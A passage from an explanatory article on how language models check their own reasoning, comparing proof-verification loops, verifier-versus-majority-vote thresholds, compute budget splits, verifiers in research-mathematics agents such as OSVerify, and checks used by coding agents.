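The progressive loop scored higher than the simple one and used fewer tokens, so how a model checks seems to matter as well as how much it computes. But each score comes from one run on six problems. Most of the gain over a single attempt came from Problem 3, where the score rose from 0 points to 6 or 7, while the score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4 in both loops. The comparison also didn't include spending 985,000 tokens on more separate attempts.

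These scores also raise doubts about the original result. A newer Gemini model in a similar loop got full marks on only one problem, whereas Huang and Yang report five complete solutions. Huang, Tang and colleagues graded the last proof from a single run against a marking scheme, while Huang and Yang ran their loop repeatedly and offer the proofs themselves as evidence. More attempts, easier marking or better prompts could each explain part of the gap.

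### When one objection is enough

Huang, Tang and colleagues also tested pessimistic verification by itself, using GPT-5-mini on 300 graded Olympiad proofs. A single check accepted 92% of correct proofs and about 32% of wrong ones (calculated from the combined score they report). Progressive checking, with at most seven checks per proof, accepted 86% of correct proofs and 16% of wrong ones. This raised the ratio between the two acceptance rates from about 2.9 to 5.4. A majority vote among repeated checks made almost no difference.

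The researchers then reread proofs that human graders had marked correct but the checks had rejected. They judged whether each objection identified a critical error, identified a minor one, or was nonsense.

| Checker | Rejections examined | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

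The evaluators were judging their own method, but the contrast between the models is large. Strong checkers mostly flagged real problems, including errors that the human graders had missed. The small Qwen model mostly reported faults that did not exist, and under this rule each such report causes a sound proof to be rejected.

*Heimdall* (2025) uses the name "pessimistic verification" for a different method, which chooses among answers by weighing each answer's average verdict against how often the solver reached it.

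### Checking only where samples disagree

When every sample gives the same answer, a checker that can only choose among them can't change the result. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, November 2026) therefore uses a checker only when samples disagree. A small model answers each problem four times. If the answers differ, the checker receives one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and judges which is sound. If it can't decide, the pipeline keeps the majority answer.

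The solvers had 4 to 12 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning. The checker was either the solver or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. In the structured version, the checker had to quote each condition from the question and mark whether the solution met it. In the free-form version, it reasoned without a set format before choosing.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
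|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks itself, structured | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, structured | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Right answer among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped approve, which could favour it as a checker. On the original problems alone, it still improved on the majority vote in all three sets.

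Self-checking lowered accuracy even though the solver often looked at the right evidence. In one problem, a girl mows lawns and earns $4 for each mowing after the first four. The solver quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing.

Agrawal and colleagues calculate how good a checker must be before it should overrule a vote. If p(v) is the chance that an answer with v votes is right, its odds are p(v) / (1 − p(v)). To prefer an answer with few votes, the ratio of the checker's true acceptance rate to its false acceptance rate must satisfy:

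a / f > odds of the majority answer / odds of the minority answer

On the GSM8K problems used for calibration, answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7%. A checker therefore needs a ratio above 32 to overrule a three-to-one vote. The solvers' ratio was 1.6 when they checked themselves, while gpt-oss-120b's was 47.5. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b's ratio was only 11.8, but most of the votes it overruled there were closer, so a lower ratio was enough.

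An engineer with access to gpt-oss-120b could also ask it to solve the problem directly, since a selector can never do better than the best of the small model's four answers. Agrawal and colleagues tested neither this nor a vote among eight answers, although they estimate from their samples that the vote would add much less than the stronger checker.

Skipping the check on unanimous answers saves the most work when the questions are easy. All the samples agreed on 74% of questions in GSM8K, but on 10% in JEEBench, a set of hard entrance-exam problems. On JEEBench, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

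### Dividing the budget

Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best way to split a compute budget C between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

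In October 2026 Iyengar adapted this rule to other tasks and compared it with simpler ones. In the test below, a judge call uses as much of the budget as generating a solution. The figures are the percentage points each rule lost compared with the best split in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
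| Adapted rule from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Split chosen from a small labelled sample | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Nine calls were never the best choice. A single call was nearly ideal on MATH-500, where the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, but not on GPQA, where their errors differed more.

Iyengar also simulated stopping work on a coding problem as soon as a program passed the public tests. This saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by about half a point. Mixing two generators helped less than expected because they failed on many of the same problems. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH, the gain was 1.6 points, whereas independent errors would have given a gain of 5.

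Choosing the right steps to check can improve accuracy more than checking more often. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) used filters to decide which intermediate steps to send to a verifier. Verifier calls per problem fell from 64 to 54, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.0% to 51.8%.

A verifier that reasons at length uses a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N(1 + M) long traces for N answers with M checks each, so generating eight answers and checking each four times takes 40 traces. A scoring model that returns a number without writing out its reasoning avoids most of this computation.

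An engineer can also cut the late checks inside the trace and use an outside verifier instead. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) stopped a reasoning model early, which reduced its tokens by a third on AIME 2024 and by more than half on CNMO, a Chinese contest. Accuracy on CNMO fell from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding eight short verification samples restored it to 55.5% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.6% to 73.3%, a gain of five problems out of 30. These results suggest that an outside check can replace some of the checking in the trace, at least on small contest sets.

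Most of the generators in these budget studies weren't reasoning models, so engineers shouldn't copy the exponents or the number of judge calls. They can still use Iyengar's approach of measuring a small labelled sample before deciding how to split the budget.

### Research agents

Agents for research mathematics still separate writing from checking, even when they use the strongest models. Liu (2026), who helped develop several such systems, describes them in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Rethlas, which Ju and colleagues paired with a Lean system, keeps the proof-writing agent's context from one draft to the next, so that failed attempts and partial results stay available. The verifier checks each draft in a fresh context containing only the proof and its references, and passes the proof only if it finds no errors or gaps.

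On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof through its web interface, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes, but with a faulty citation. Rethlas has to quote every outside theorem in full, and the one it needed was in a copyrighted book. It cited a survey instead, but the theorem it cited did not include the claim the proof relied on.

Danus, a later system, lets several agents build on a shared collection of verified lemmas. In one run of about five days, 3,157 lemmas passed the verifier, and the main theorem needed 499 of them. If each accepted lemma had an independent 0.1% chance of being false (an invented figure), the chance that all 499 were true would be about 61%. A long project therefore needs a much stricter verifier than a single proof does.

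OSVerify is a response to this problem. One agent divides a proof into parts and proposes possible errors. Another examines each proposed error and classes it as unreal, minor or substantial. As with DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verification, the second job is the easier one. Liu reports these results with gpt-oss-120b, when each method could reject at most 5% of valid proofs:

| Share of invalid proofs rejected | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
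|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. OSVerify also beat voting whenever the two used the same number of tokens. Error detection therefore depended on the procedure as well as the token budget, at least with this model.

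OSVerify has also found errors that stronger models missed. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement in number theory, in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify found an error in it using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions still held. Liu chose these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often OSVerify succeeds where ordinary review fails.

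Stronger models have made parts of these systems unnecessary. Pharos, the successor to Danus, dropped the second model used as an expert adviser. Its workers spend one to two hours on each lemma instead of about ten minutes. But Pharos kept the separate verifier and the shared collection of lemmas. Liu expects components that compensate for a model's weaknesses to disappear, but sees no clear reason for separate roles and limited contexts to go away.

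### Coding agents

Coding agents can do much of their checking as they work. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes the model as testing and evaluating its results as it goes. But Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent still advises users to supply a check that Claude can run, such as tests, a build or a screenshot to compare against. Without one, Claude stops when the work "looks done", and the user has to notice every mistake.

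Outside evidence matters more as tasks get longer, because people have fewer chances to correct the agent. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* recommended giving the model tools to operate the interface it is building. It also suggested running a basic test of the whole program before adding new features.

An agent can also check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "over-verification" and self-correction among the topics in its advice for individual models. An old instruction to double-check everything may therefore make a newer model waste effort. Anthropic has been removing other instructions too. Software developer Simon Willison wrote in July 2026 that the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had recently shrunk by 80%.

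Some checks still happen after the agent has finished. Willison reports that people at Anthropic review critical changes to Claude Code, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the tool's "outer layers". Human reviewers can then focus on the code where wrongly accepting a change would do the most damage.

### When to drop, change or add a check

A second pass that can replace an answer is worth keeping only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. If p is the generator's accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that the pass fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils, the condition is:

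(1 − p)r > ps, or r / s > p / (1 − p)

For a second pass to raise accuracy, r has to exceed s when the generator is 50% accurate, and has to exceed 19 times s when it is 95% accurate. A pass that helped one generator can therefore harm a better one. This may be why an already accurate DeepSeek model solved a few problems fewer with Zou and colleagues' forward check. An engineer should measure r and s on problems with known answers and drop the pass if r is too low relative to s. The sample has to be large, because 200 problems at 95% accuracy provide only ten wrong answers.

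A checking pass that can only reject outputs needs a retry or a fallback. In Iyengar's tests with a coding agent, the best policy was to use no filter when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter threshold when it had four or more.

If the reasoning trace often reaches its token limit, the model may need more tokens rather than a critic. Gemini's unfinished Olympiad drafts improved once it could continue. Raising the limit, where possible, is a simple test to run before building a checking loop.

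A different checker is worth trying when the current one keeps approving the same wrong answers. Agrawal and colleagues turned a loss into a gain by replacing the solvers' self-checks with checks by gpt-oss-120b. If the new checker is much stronger than the generator, engineers should also test it as the generator.

When no better model is available, changing the checking task can help. Progressive checks and OSVerify both direct the model to smaller parts of a proof, and they did better than repeated judgments of the whole proof. Rejecting a proof after a single objection suits work where accepting a flawed proof would have serious consequences, but only if the checker rarely reports faults that don't exist. Researchers can find out how often it does by reading a sample of its objections, as Huang, Tang and colleagues did.

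A tool helps more than rereading when the answer depends on something outside the text, such as a file, a calculation or the behaviour of a program. The verifier in the *VeriHarness* experiments gained more from access to files and tools than from rereading the attempts. For code, a test that the agent can run takes little effort and provides evidence that rereading can't. The test's expected results should come from the user or from an independent reading of the request.
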